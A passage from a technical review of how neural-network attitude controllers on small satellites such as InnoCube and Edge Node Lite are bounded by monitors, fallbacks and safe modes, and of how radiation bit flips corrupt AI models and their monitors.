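The improvement is large, but it comes from discarding images, for which the network gives no usable answer. Even within the intended conditions, the network missed 13 percent of the mannequins, and a check on height, speed and angle cannot catch such errors.

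In another test, the team put three layers of clear tape over the lens to blur the picture. The images' brightness, colour saturation and entropy (a measure of contrast) hardly changed, but the amount of edges fell from at least 0.1 without tape to at most 0.01 with it. A monitor that measured only the first three properties would have missed the blur. Designers therefore have to guess in advance which measurements will reveal a fault.

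BetterNet, the performance monitor that Hobbs and colleagues describe, predicts how well the controller is performing from signals inside its network. (They call it an AI watchdog, but it is not a watchdog timer.) Engineers fit its statistical model to simulated runs, and the model also detects conditions that differ from those simulations. On data from a satellite, the predicted performance began to fall about 350 seconds before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement. But the satellite had correctly turned away from its target to avoid the Sun, so a low prediction can mean that the task has become impossible rather than that the network has failed.

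False alarms are likely to outnumber real ones when failures are rare. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 95 percent of bad decisions but also flags 1 percent of good ones. In 1,000 decisions it raises about 11 alarms, and on average only one is real. A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but causes the monitor to miss more failures.

The network's own confidence cannot replace an independent check. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) point out in *GURU* that a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never encountered, which is when such a check matters most. Performance monitors are better used to warn operators or trigger a switch to a conventional controller, while simple physical limits protect the satellite.

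### Keeping the mission going

Unlike safe mode, which suspends the mission, runtime assurance tries to keep it going. In the Sun example, the backup stops the turn in about 22 seconds, and the network can regain control as soon as it commands a different direction. Recovery from safe mode usually takes days. Hobbs and colleagues add that in flight tests, where time is limited, correcting a network near a limit yields more data than ending the test.

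However, runtime assurance needs a good model, a current estimate of the satellite's state and healthy actuators, while safe mode is designed for situations in which any of these may have failed. The two should therefore be used in sequence. A filter or a braking manoeuvre handles a bad command, a conventional controller takes over if the network keeps issuing them, and safe mode handles faults in the satellite itself.

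Moving along this sequence requires counting interventions, because a filter that corrects the network every few seconds can keep the satellite safe for weeks while hiding that the network no longer works. European aviation guidance calls for a backup to take over from a failing learned component, but Torens and colleagues find it unclear whether the component may be switched on again. For a satellite, a reasonable rule would be to let the network return to control automatically a few times, then keep the conventional controller in charge until operators have looked at the data.

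The monitor's own sensors can also fail. Auto GCAS does not act if a system it depends on has failed, because a recovery based on bad data could fly the aircraft into the ground. This is acceptable because there is normally a conscious pilot. A satellite has nobody on board to take over, so an inactive monitor would leave the network in control with no protection. Loss of the monitor's data should therefore itself shut off the network and, if the conventional controller needs the same data, trigger safe mode.

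## What protected the satellites that have flown learned controllers?

The satellites that have flown learned controllers had simpler protection than the full sequence of filter, backup controller and safe mode. They stayed safe mostly because the tests were short, other software limited what the network could do, and pointing the wrong way for a while did no harm. As far as the published results show, no monitor has had to take control from a network in orbit.

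Few satellites have flown learned controllers so far. Lupu and colleagues list 14 other missions that carried machine learning or earlier kinds of AI, and on most of them the software only analysed data. Phi-Sat-1, a European CubeSat that launched in 2020, used a network to detect clouds so it could send down only the useful images. InnoCube and the satellites that followed it, by contrast, turned in response to a network's output.

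### InnoCube: a network that drives the wheels

The University of Würzburg's project, LeLaR, began after engineers had finished designing the InnoCube satellite, so the team had to use the hardware already on board, which included three reaction wheels, magnetic coils, a gyroscope and a 40-megahertz microcontroller. When a reaction wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. LeLaR's neural network has three hidden layers of 64 nodes. Once a second, it takes in 39 numbers, including the attitude error, the rotation rates and the wheel speeds, and commands a torque for each wheel.

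Djebko and colleagues based the safety design on a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, the kind of study that the European handbook recommends as the first step toward a safety cage. They identified three main ways in which an experiment could spin the satellite too fast:

- A faulty controller speeds up the wheels.
- The wheels absorb momentum from outside disturbances, then release it into the satellite when they lose power.
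- The magnetic coils receive wrong commands for a long time.

A fast spin would strain the flexible antenna rods, weaken the radio link and make the solar panels less effective. The monitor's limit of 20 degrees per second about each axis guards against this. The team also capped the wheels' speed and torque, which limits how fast the satellite can spin.

The effect of the speed cap follows from the conservation of angular momentum. Suppose the satellite is at rest and its wheels have stopped. If a wheel with moment of inertia $J_w$ then spins up to a speed $\Omega$, the satellite turns the other way at a rate

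$$\omega = \frac{J_w\,\Omega}{J},$$

where $J$ is the satellite's moment of inertia about the same axis. Each wheel has a moment of inertia of 0.0000568 kg·m². The satellite's is 0.0428 kg·m² about X, one of its short axes, but only 0.00985 kg·m² about Z, its long axis. It is therefore much easier to spin about Z, and the team gave the Z wheel a lower cap.

| Limit on the wheels | Highest rate about X (degrees per second) | Highest rate about Z (degrees per second) |
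|---|---|---|
| None beyond the wheels' rated momentum | 40 | 175 |
| First test: 1,000 rpm, and 500 for Z | 8 | 17 |
| Later tests: 1,500 rpm, and 700 for Z | 12 | 24 |

In the first test, the wheel-speed caps alone would have kept a satellite that started from rest below 20 degrees per second. The team then raised the caps enough that a faulty network could exceed the limit about the long axis, so the satellite also needed a rate monitor. A satellite that is already turning could reach higher rates. InnoCube was turning at 6 degrees per second about Z when one manoeuvre began in December 2025. A wheel already spinning at its cap could also reverse to the cap in the other direction, doubling the change in the satellite's rate to 48 degrees per second.

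The torque limit gives the monitor time to act. At the later setting of 100 rpm per second, a faulty network would need about 6 seconds to bring the satellite from rest to 20 degrees per second about Z, compared with less than 2 seconds at full torque. If the monitor failed, the wheel cap would limit the damage, because from rest the satellite could exceed the rate limit by only about 4 degrees per second.

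### Why InnoCube could simply stop

The monitor runs in its own software module, in parallel with the control loop. It checks all the attitude system's telemetry against rules that operators can change by command. If a value exceeds its limit, the software disables the controller and sends no further commands to the wheels or coils. After a set time it also cuts the wheels' power. Operators have to reset the system before another experiment can start.

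This fallback does not require InnoCube to find the Sun, because the satellite's solar panels keep it powered while it tumbles. It does not need working wheels either. That was an advantage in flight, where the wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after the software switched them on. A backup that had to use them to slow the satellite's rotation could have been unable to act for that long.

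Stopping also returns the satellite to roughly the rotation it had before the experiment, because the wheels give back the momentum they took from it as they run down. It does not remove momentum that came from outside the satellite, the second item in the failure analysis. InnoCube was unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's field constantly exerts a torque on it, as it does on a compass needle. One set of coils cancels most of this magnetism but leaves about 0.11 A·m². In a field of 40 microteslas, that could add at most about 0.004 N·m·s of momentum in 15 minutes, which is nearly all that the Z wheel can hold at 700 rpm.

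The team limited unsupervised experiments to 15 minutes for safety and to save power. By the estimate above, that limit also kept the stored momentum manageable. Longer experiments will need the coils to remove momentum from the wheels. Djebko and colleagues plan to let the network control the coils next, which will make the third item in the failure analysis a real possibility.

The monitor is a separate module, but it is not fully independent of the network. Both are part of the attitude control software, which runs on one microcontroller, and both rely on the same gyroscope. If the gyroscope stuck at a low reading, neither would detect a spin. The wheel caps and the time limit would still protect the satellite because they don't depend on the gyroscope.

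### How well the network steered

The first test took place on 30 October 2025, between 11:40 and 11:49 a.m. Central European Time, according to the University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025). InnoCube could not yet run stored command lists for these experiments, so operators commanded the manoeuvre live during the pass. The network brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds and held it there for more than four and a half minutes.

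That network had been trained without a limit on rotation rate, so it might have triggered the monitor on a longer turn. The team then trained it further with a penalty for exceeding 10 degrees per second, which InnoCube's operators recommended to leave a buffer below the monitor's limit. This gave the controller and fault protection the coordination Rasmussen wanted without requiring them to share any software.

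In December, the retrained network made the same turn seven times in one session and six different turns in another. In all 13 turns, it came within 1 degree of the target and stayed there for at least 15 seconds. InnoCube's conventional controller met this criterion in three of the seven repeated turns and two of the six different ones. It succeeded in all of them when the team relaxed the criterion to 2 degrees. The comparison favours the network because engineers had tuned the conventional controller for a mission that needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees, so Lu and colleagues treat its results as context.

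The real satellite was harder to control than the simulated one. The seven repeated turns took between 44 and 96 seconds to settle in orbit, but between 14 and 38 in simulation. Besides starting late, the wheels sometimes did not respond to commands near zero speed, and their measured speed could jump by more than 150 rpm when the real speed had not changed. The training had included none of this behavior, so the turns are good evidence that the network can cope with some faults it has never met. The false jumps are more of a problem for a monitor than for the network, because a wheel turning safely at 600 rpm could appear to break a limit of 700. A wheel-speed monitor therefore needs a persistence filter.

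The accuracy figures measure how well the network followed the gyroscope, as the team intended, but they do not establish where the satellite was pointing. InnoCube has no star camera, and in these tests the software calculated its attitude by adding up gyroscope readings. An uncorrected gyroscope error of 0.1 degrees per second about the long axis, roughly the spread that the team assumed in training, would let the satellite turn 9 degrees off target in 90 seconds while its telemetry showed a steady aim.

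The monitor did not have to act in any of the experiments. Frank Puppe of the University of Würzburg expects the flight to make AI methods much more acceptable in space research, and the university suggests in its announcement that these methods could become vital to the survival of distant spacecraft. The flight supports the first claim better than the second, because the plan for protecting InnoCube was to turn the network off.

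### Edge Node Lite: a model that tracks the Moon

The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, flew a payload called Edge Node Lite on a CubeSat at an altitude of about 500 kilometres. The payload carries a thermal camera and an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer with a graphics processor. The company and researchers at Caltech ran 12 experiments on it over about a year. Some used a neural network to keep the satellite pointed at the Moon.

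The last stage of the network's training took place in orbit. The satellite took thermal pictures of the Moon, people on the ground marked the Moon in 40 of them, and the team sent the labels back up. In August 2025, the payload trained the network with these labels for about 13 minutes. The labels took up 172 kilobytes, compared with 6.5 megabytes for a complete network, which matters when contact with the ground is short. But Hobbs and colleagues point out that training on board limits how much the model can be tested before use, so safety depends more on monitors in flight.

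To track the Moon, the system repeated five steps:

1. The network marked which pixels of the latest picture belonged to the Moon.
2. A program calculated the centre of those pixels.
3. A Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a prediction of how the target moves, smoothed the result.
4. Another program multiplied the Moon's distance from the centre of the picture by a number called the gain, and turned the result into an attitude target.
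5. The satellite's conventional attitude control made the turn.

The first attempt, in November 2025, ended when the code crashed. Lupu and colleagues measured the first three minutes of each of the next six attempts. The picture is 640 by 512 pixels, so no point in it is more than about 410 pixels from the centre.

| Date | Gain | Average error (pixels) | Range of the error in the last 30 seconds (pixels) |
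|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 2 | 168 | 127 |
| 6 January 2026 | 2 | 200 | 613 |
| 9 January | 2 | 580 | 2,336 |
| 10 January | 1 | 177 | 727 |
| 26 January | 0.5 | 7 | 20 |
| 30 January | 0.5 | 14 | 4 |

In the December run, the Kalman filter's estimate diverged. In the early runs, up to 10 January, the satellite overshot the Moon and swung from side to side, partly because someone had set the gain to 2 by mistake. With that gain, if the Moon appeared 10 pixels to the left of centre, the satellite aimed for a point 20 pixels to the left.

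Delay made this worse, because the satellite was always responding to an old picture. In a simple model where the picture is one frame old, the error $e$ at each frame follows

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - g\,e_{k-1},$$

where $g$ is the gain. For the gains in the table, the swings change in size by a factor of $\sqrt{g}$ with every frame. They grow by about 40 percent a frame at a gain of 2, persist at a gain of 1 and shrink by about 30 percent a frame at a gain of 0.5. The flight followed much the same pattern. The real system was more complicated, and the team changed other things too. It reduced the camera's buffer from four frames to one and doubled the frame rate. It also tried smoothing the commands over 4 seconds, which proved counterproductive for tracking a target quickly.

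The large errors came from conventional code around the network. The team attributes only the small remaining wobble to the network, which drew the Moon's edge imperfectly. A fallback layer that monitored only the network would therefore have missed most of what went wrong.

The model's mistakes can also cause further mistakes. Many of the thermal pictures had streaks, probably because the Sun crossed the camera's view while the satellite was turning. A satellite that swings too far may therefore get worse pictures to steer by. The error in the table might not reveal these mistakes, because it measures the distance to where the software placed the Moon. If the network mistook something else for the Moon and tracked it steadily, the error would be small.

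### Safeguards that limit the experiment

The team expected experiments to fail and designed both the payload and the satellite to tolerate it.

| Place | Safeguard | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | The flight computer controls its power, and usually leaves it on for less than an hour | An experiment that does not stop |
| Payload | A separate microcontroller switches the Jetson on and off and can still send basic data | A Jetson that no longer starts |
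| Payload | Each experiment runs in a software container with limited access to files | An experiment that damages other software |
| Payload | Two processor cores are reserved for running commands | An experiment that uses up the processor |
| Flight computer | A hardware watchdog timer restarts it unless its lowest-priority task responds every 10 seconds | Software that stalls or takes all the computing time |
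| Flight computer | It starts from a read-only copy of its software after every power reset | A bad software update |
| Power system | Safe mode turns off the payloads if the battery voltage, battery temperature or electronics temperature passes a threshold | A drained battery or overheating |
| Power system | A main reset cuts and restores power to nearly all the electronics | A fault that a software restart does not clear |

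The watchdog checks the lowest-priority task, which runs only when no higher-priority task needs the processor. If that task responds on time, no other task can be stuck in a loop that blocks it.

The satellite also has antennas that work in almost any direction, so it can stay in contact even if it is pointing the wrong way. The team still found at least one weakness before flight, when the Jetson lost power during a ground test of the training software.

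All of these safeguards limit the resources an experiment can use or help the satellite recover afterwards. None checks whether an attitude target is sensible. On 9 January, the commanded point ended up 2,357 pixels from the centre of the picture, far outside the camera's view. A command like that would pass every check in the table. A fixed rule rejecting any point outside the picture would have taken one line of code, but in some early runs the software did not even keep the filter's output inside the picture.

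The missing check did little harm on this satellite because conventional software still made the turns, the radio worked in any attitude, and the satellite had no thrusters that could waste fuel. A satellite with a narrow antenna or an instrument that sunlight can damage would need a check on the target itself.

### A controller that had to avoid the Sun

In the flight test that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the network itself had to keep the satellite within a safety limit. The network, trained by reinforcement learning, chose attitude targets for a CubeSat, and the satellite's conventional control made the turns. The CubeSat had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. That direction was fixed relative to the orbit, so the Sun sometimes appeared to move close to it.

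The team tested the controller in increasingly realistic stages:

- It ran thousands of simulations with textbook equations, some of which searched for conditions that would make the network fail.
- It then used a more detailed simulation of the actual satellite.
- In ten tests, the network ran on the flight type of processor while a simulator responded to its commands.
- In eight more, the commands also passed through a twin of the satellite's attitude control board, which drove real reaction wheels.

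The processor tests found an error in the calculation of the attitude targets. They also showed that the network was issuing commands too often, before the satellite had settled after the previous one. This second problem appeared only because the simulator responded to the commands, so replaying recorded data would have missed it. But none of the hardware tests included a faulty sensor or wheel, so they revealed little about how the network would behave after a failure.

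In orbit, the network kept the sensor pointed at its target until the Sun approached, then turned it away. The sensor stayed at least 45 degrees from the Sun. After about 1,250 seconds it no longer met the pointing requirement, which was correct if that requirement conflicted with avoiding the Sun. No attitude can satisfy both requirements once the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target.

The satellite's attitude usually stayed within 5 degrees of the ground tests' results. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground testing can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. But they made the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, which nobody could have known precisely beforehand. The comparison is good evidence that the simulators represent the satellite well, but weaker evidence that they would have predicted this flight.

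### The forecast and the missing guardrail results

The prediction from BetterNet, the performance monitor, began to fall at about 900 seconds, giving 350 seconds' warning of the missed requirement. Its measure of unfamiliarity stayed low, which was correct because the team had simulated similar situations. If a backup controller had been waiting, it would have had plenty of time to take over.

This flight gives little evidence of how much BetterNet adds, because a short geometric calculation could have warned that the two requirements were about to conflict. The Sun's path is predictable, and in low orbit it moves about 22 degrees in 350 seconds relative to a direction fixed to the orbit. BetterNet would add more if it could forecast network failures that geometry could not predict, but none occurred on this flight. One correct forecast is also not enough to estimate its false-alarm rate.

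The satellite also carried runtime assurance, which Hobbs and colleagues call guardrails, but they left the analysis of its performance for later work. The controller grew out of research at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which in July announced what appears to be the same flight (AFRL, 2026). According to the announcement, the network controlled the satellite's orientation within a single orbit, while the performance monitor and guardrails ran in "shadow mode", calculating how they would respond but not intervening.

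If this was the same flight, the network's own training kept the sensor away from the Sun. The network ran on top of conventional attitude control and whatever fault protection the satellite had. That fault protection was probably similar to Edge Node Lite's, since three engineers worked on both projects and both ran their experiments in software containers on small satellites of the same size.

Shadow mode is a sensible first step. It lets a team count false alarms before letting a monitor interrupt a working controller. It cannot test the takeover, though, because the satellite never follows the backup's commands.

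### A day of commands that other software approved

A more recent flight gave a monitor authority over the satellite's commands. In August 2026, Shield AI (2026), a US defence company, announced that its Hivemind software had run on a NOVI Space satellite. Hivemind planned images and pointing for the real satellite and five simulated ones while tracking battery charge and the condition of the spacecraft. Before the satellite carried out a command, software from another company, Sedaro, had to approve it using an onboard model of the satellite. The satellite executed 189 approved commands in 24 hours.

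This comes closer to runtime assurance than any of the earlier flights, and it lasted much longer. The satellite carried out only one command every seven or eight minutes on average, so Sedaro's software had far more time to simulate each result than a monitor of InnoCube's wheels would have.

The announcement gives no count of rejected commands. If Sedaro's software rejected none, the test shows that the two programs can work together but not that the check can stop a bad command. Shield AI also calls Hivemind an AI pilot without explaining how much of it comes from a trained model, so the flight is better evidence about having one program check another's commands than about learned control.

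### Comparing the flights

| Flight | What the learned software or AI controlled | Longest test | What limited or replaced it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnoCube | Wheel torques | 15 minutes | Limits on the wheels, a rate monitor and an idle tumble | The monitor never acted |
| Edge Node Lite | Attitude targets, from pictures | Usually under an hour with the payload on | Time and power limits, restarts and safe mode | Early runs failed, and the satellite went on to fly later ones |
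| The Aerospace Corporation's controller | Attitude targets | Within one orbit, by AFRL's account | Conventional attitude control below it, with guardrails only observing | The network avoided the Sun itself |
| Hivemind | Images, pointing and other tasks | 24 hours | A second program that had to approve each command | 189 commands approved |

The test that gave a learned controller the most direct control had the strictest time limit. InnoCube's network could have caused a dangerous spin within seconds, so its team set limits on the wheels themselves and kept the tests short. Hivemind could run for a day because its commands were slow enough for other software to check.

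InnoCube's fallback is the crudest of the four but the best justified, because the limits on the wheels follow from basic physics and the satellite can survive with everything switched off. However, it ends the experiment at the first violation, which is a small loss for a test but would be a serious one for a satellite serving customers.

### What short tests on small satellites cannot show

Too few tests have taken place to establish reliability. Djebko and colleagues describe 16 manoeuvres by InnoCube's networks, all of which reached the target. Even if every manoeuvre had the same independent chance of failure, 16 successes would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 17 percent. The manoeuvres took place in five sessions that lasted at most 75 minutes in total. A satellite that needs constant attitude control would use its controller for about 7,000 times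 as long in a year.

Short tests also miss slow errors. Hitomi's false estimate of its rotation took several hours to turn the telescope away from the Sun. In a 15-minute test, the same error would have turned it by about 5 degrees. A time limit is therefore an excellent safeguard, but we learn little from the test about what would happen without it. A network might also handle worn wheels or a battery's gradual loss of capacity badly, but only after months.

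These teams could take risks partly because their satellites were cheap and could point the wrong way without damage. A large satellite may have solar panels that must face the Sun, a telescope that sunlight can damage, or long booms that a spin can break. It usually turns more slowly, which gives a monitor more time, but it may not be able to tumble harmlessly as InnoCube could. Its engineers would need a backup that actively steers it, and no flight has yet shown one taking over from a network.

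Operators could learn more about the fallbacks by triggering them on purpose. InnoCube's team can change the monitor's limits by command, so it could lower the rate limit until an ordinary turn exceeded it. A healthy network would then trigger the shutdown at a harmless speed, and the team could watch the satellite go idle, the wheels run down and the batteries recharge. Commanding a deliberately bad attitude target would show whether a guardrail can catch the error and bring the satellite back. Such rehearsals would be an easy way to avoid repeating the mistake made with Hitomi, whose thruster settings went untested until the satellite needed them.

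## What does radiation in low orbit do to a model and its monitor?

The flight tests so far relied on the network staying exactly as its team had trained it. In orbit, a single particle of radiation can alter a number in the memory of the network or its monitor and leave both programs running. Radiation in low Earth orbit is fairly mild, but the chips that run large AI models are designed for data centres and lack most of the protection that spacecraft processors have traditionally had.

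### How radiation affects electronics

The gradual damage depends on the total ionising dose, the energy a chip has absorbed from radiation since launch. Charge builds up in the chip's insulating layers until its transistors leak current or stop switching properly. Engineers measure the dose in rads, where one rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram of material.

A single particle can cause a sudden fault. In a single-event upset, the particle flips a bit in memory or in the middle of a calculation. If the bit belongs to the logic that runs the device, the device may stop until something resets it or cuts its power, a fault called a functional interrupt. In a latch-up, the particle opens a path for current from the power supply straight to ground. The current flows until the power is cut, and it can burn out the chip before then.

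At altitudes around 500 kilometres, many upsets come from protons that the Earth's magnetic field traps in the inner radiation belt. The field's axis passes about 500 kilometres from the Earth's centre, so the belt comes lowest over Brazil and the South Atlantic. A satellite crosses this region, the South Atlantic Anomaly, on several orbits a day, and most of its proton upsets can occur during these crossings of a few minutes each. Exposure rises steeply with altitude because a higher satellite flies deeper into the belt.

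Radiation exposure also depends on inclination, the angle between the orbit and the equator. An orbit close to the equator passes north of the worst of the South Atlantic Anomaly. A polar orbit crosses both the anomaly and the regions near the poles where Earth's magnetic field gives little protection from cosmic rays and solar storms.

Shielding reduces the dose more than it reduces upsets. Ten millimetres of aluminium stops protons below roughly 50 million electronvolts (MeV), which would otherwise add a lot to the dose, but faster protons and most cosmic rays pass through and can still flip bits.

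A commercial accelerator in a mild orbit could make more errors than a radiation-hardened processor in a harsher place. Interplanetary probes have no planetary magnetic field to deflect cosmic rays, and Jupiter's radiation belts are far stronger than the Earth's, but such probes usually carry computers that tolerate more radiation. Lupu and colleagues note that the main computer on NASA's Perseverance rover, launched in 2020, uses a hardened processor that runs at 200 megahertz with 256 megabytes of memory. That is much too little for a large language model. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes hardened chips as several generations behind commercial ones and rules them out for affordable AI computing in orbit, although Starlink satellites use them for some functions.

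### One flipped bit in a network

A neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A common format gives each weight 32 bits: one for the sign $s$, eight for the exponent $E$ and 23 for the fraction $f$. For ordinary values, the weight is

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times (1+f).$$

A weight of 0.5 has $E = 126$ and $f = 0$. The effect of one flip depends almost entirely on where it lands.

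| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 |
| Highest bit of the fraction | 0.75 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1 |
| Second-highest bit of the exponent | About 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest bit of the exponent | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The last flip adds 128 to $E$, which multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$. Every weight smaller than 2 has a zero in that position, and most weights in a trained network are smaller than 2, so a flip there nearly always makes the number enormous. (A weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or an invalid value.)

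Suppose this happens in a controller like InnoCube's. The damaged weight multiplies its input, and the product is far larger than every other term in the node's sum. If the node applies tanh, which squeezes any sum into the range from −1 to 1, its output sticks at one end of the range. If it applies ReLU, which passes positive sums unchanged, a huge positive sum goes on to the next layer and may reach the output. The software then clips the command to the wheels' torque limit, so the satellite receives a valid command, on time, for the largest torque allowed in one direction.

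A bit flip during a calculation corrupts one output, while a bit flip in a stored weight can corrupt every output until the weight is reloaded. At InnoCube's later torque limit, one second of wrong torque about the long axis changes the satellite's rotation rate by about 3.5 degrees per second, and the next correct command starts to reverse the change. A corrupted weight could hold the torque at that limit until the rate monitor shut the network off.

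Very large numbers can also get past a badly written monitor. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives an invalid value called NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another value is false. A monitor that rejects a command only if it is above the limit will therefore accept NaN. It is safer to accept a command only if it is within the limits.

Many networks store their weights as 8-bit integers to save memory. If the integers from −127 to 127 represent weights from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 64. Flipping the top bit changes it to −64, or about −0.5. A single flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps, which limits the harm but also makes the error hard to spot, because −0.5 is an ordinary weight.

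The limit applies only to the stored weights. Chips usually add up the products of 8-bit numbers in a 32-bit register called an accumulator. The largest possible sum of 4,096 such products is about 66 million, but a flip in either of the register's top two bits changes the sum by more than a billion. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tests protection against such errors by writing flips into the accumulators of an NVIDIA H100.

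### Most flips do nothing

A damaged number may not affect a program's output, because the program may overwrite it before using it, multiply it by zero, or round the difference away. To measure how often the output survives, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers of an NVIDIA A100 while it ran six small language models. About 78 percent of runs with one random flip finished with the correct output, compared with only about 14 percent of runs with eight. That is almost exactly the rate expected if the eight flips acted independently ($0.783^8 \approx 0.14$), so the flips seem neither to have offset each other's effects nor to have made them much worse.

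Most of the bad runs crashed. GPUs do a lot of arithmetic on addresses, the numbers that locate data in memory. A bit flip in an address often makes it point to memory the program isn't allowed to access, and the GPU then stops the program. Silent errors were much rarer. The team found 200 in 18,000 runs with one flip each. In one of them, a flip in the highest exponent bit turned 0.2 into $6.8 \times 10^{37}$. Flips in that position caused silent errors in up to 24 percent of runs, compared with less than 1 percent for the low bits.

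These results can help engineers decide which bits to protect, but they don't predict how often errors will happen in orbit, because the team picked instructions at random and particles can hit any part of the chip. Flipping only one bit at a time may also be too simple a test. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports simulations of a commercial GPU down to its logic gates, in which single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip errors that reached the output.

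### Thirty-nine birds

Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) detected a lasting silent error in a proton-beam test in Poland, reported in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*. They ran an image classifier under Linux on a commercial circuit board. They showed it ten pictures in random order, in blocks of 100, and reloaded the accelerator and the model after each block.

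In one block, the first 61 answers were correct. The next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird. The program kept returning answers every 23 or 24 milliseconds, so a watchdog timer would not have detected the fault. The operating system logged no related error, and the latest checks of memory and power looked normal. The wrong answers stopped after about 0.9 seconds only because the scheduled reload ended the block. The next block failed to start, so it is unclear whether the reload had cleared the fault.

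At one command a second, a controller like InnoCube's could cause a dangerous spin with far fewer than 39 wrong commands in a row.

The team counted nine events, of which two were cases of wrong answers and seven were interruptions. Two interruptions cleared when operators restarted a program, four took a reboot or board reset, and the last ended after operators turned off the beam and cycled the power. The monitored exposure corresponds to very roughly 36 years in a shielded low orbit, or one event every four years, based on the conversion between protons and dose in Google's chip tests. This estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude because the beams had different energies.

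All nine events happened under a wide beam that also covered the board's main memory, which had no error correction, and none happened under a narrow beam aimed at the processor. The memory may have caused them, but Memon and colleagues don't conclude that it did, because they ran all the narrow-beam tests first and the board had taken a larger dose by the time they widened the beam.

They also cite an earlier neutron-beam test in which Agiakatsikas and colleagues ran a larger classifier 5,985 times. In 2,886 runs, the scores were wrong but the chosen category was right. Only 46 gave a wrong category, and 89 crashed. A controller is less protected from wrong numbers because it sends the numbers themselves to the satellite, rather than a category chosen from them. Feedback can correct small errors at the next step, but not a large error that keeps returning.

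### Google's beam tests

The best figures for a data-centre accelerator come from Google's *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of the company's Trillium chip in a 67 MeV proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The chip ran at full power with its heatsinks on, so the team fired the beam from below, through the chassis, a second heatsink and the circuit board. The dose rate ranged from about 2 to 1,000 rads a minute. For a satellite in a polar orbit with the equivalent of 10 millimetres of aluminium around the chip, the team estimated a dose of 150 rads a year, which the lowest test rate would deliver in 75 minutes.

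Total dose was a smaller problem than sudden faults. The chip's high-bandwidth memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rads, nearly three times the 750 rads expected in a five-year mission, and one chip received 15,000 rads without permanent failure from the dose. Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, called the chips "surprisingly radiation-hard for space applications". That is a fair description of their resistance to lasting damage, but sudden faults were much more frequent. The last column of the table assumes that the equipment runs continuously at 150 rads a year.

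| Fault | Average dose per event (rads) | Average time between events in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no error signal | 17 | 41 days |
| Memory error that the chip detected but could not correct | 44 | 3.5 months |
| Crash of the host server, from its memory | 400 | 2.7 years |
| Crash of the host server, from its processor | 450 | 3 years |
| Crash of the accelerator | 5,000 | 33 years |

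On the accelerator, silent errors were about 300 times as common as crashes, whereas Chai and colleagues saw far more crashes than silent errors on a GPU. The chips differ, and so do the test methods, since flipping bits in a GPU's registers leaves much of the chip untested. A team that plans its monitoring around crashes needs to test the chip it will fly.

At one answer a second, silent errors would make roughly one answer in 3 million wrong, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider probably acceptable for running a model. They are less sure about training, where an error can end up in the weights. Their judgement seems right for a chatbot, but about nine silent errors a year is a lot for a chip that steers a satellite if any of them can persist. The tests could not measure persistence because the software stopped at the first significant error. A small controller would use less of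 the chip than the test's transformer did, so fewer particles would hit the parts it uses.

The beam also contained only protons. Heavier cosmic rays are rarer but deposit far more charge, so they are a more severe test for latch-up. Errors would cluster in the South Atlantic Anomaly and during solar storms, so error rates at those times would be higher than the averages.

### Little evidence from orbit

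Google launched a satellite carrying four of its AI chips on 1 October 2026, and a language model on board has since answered prompts from the ground. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* that the satellite can power only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes, and that radiation tests are still to come. At the error rate measured in the beam tests, Google would need about 3,000 of these 20-minute runs to expect one silent error. It could collect errors faster by running a chip when the satellite passes through the South Atlantic Anomaly.

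In August 2022, the Aerospace Corporation tested storage drives for Edge Node Lite by putting seven drives of four models in a 202 MeV proton beam for about eight hours in total. During the test, small computers wrote patterns to the drives and checked whether they read back correctly. The Western Digital drives had a tenth as many functional interrupts as the other two brands, and one drive from another maker failed permanently. Lupu and colleagues expect the chosen model, at about 500 kilometres, to have one interrupt every two years that needs a power cycle to clear, and about a 10 percent chance of permanent failure within two years.

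The test did not properly assess total dose, and the team could not rule out latch-up because it could not measure the drives' current. After switching from 100-gigabyte blocks to 1-gigabyte blocks, the team also found a few wrong bytes, a possible sign of silent corruption.

The team checked every file on the drive after six months in orbit and again after a year, and found no corruption. The drive was on for only about 45 hours that year, so this is decent evidence about stored data but almost none about a drive in constant use. The team saw no sign of radiation effects, but it did not check the GPU's arithmetic in orbit.

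### Ways to catch a silent error

No single method covers both the stored weights and the calculation.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One flipped bit in a word, and usually two | Errors in the arithmetic | About an eighth more memory |
| Scrubbing | Flips that build up in memory between uses | Several flips in one word from a single particle | Memory traffic and power |
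| Checksum on the weights | Any likely change to the stored model | Errors in the arithmetic or the input | Time to reread the model |
| Range check | Huge or invalid values | Wrong values of ordinary size | A comparison for each value checked |
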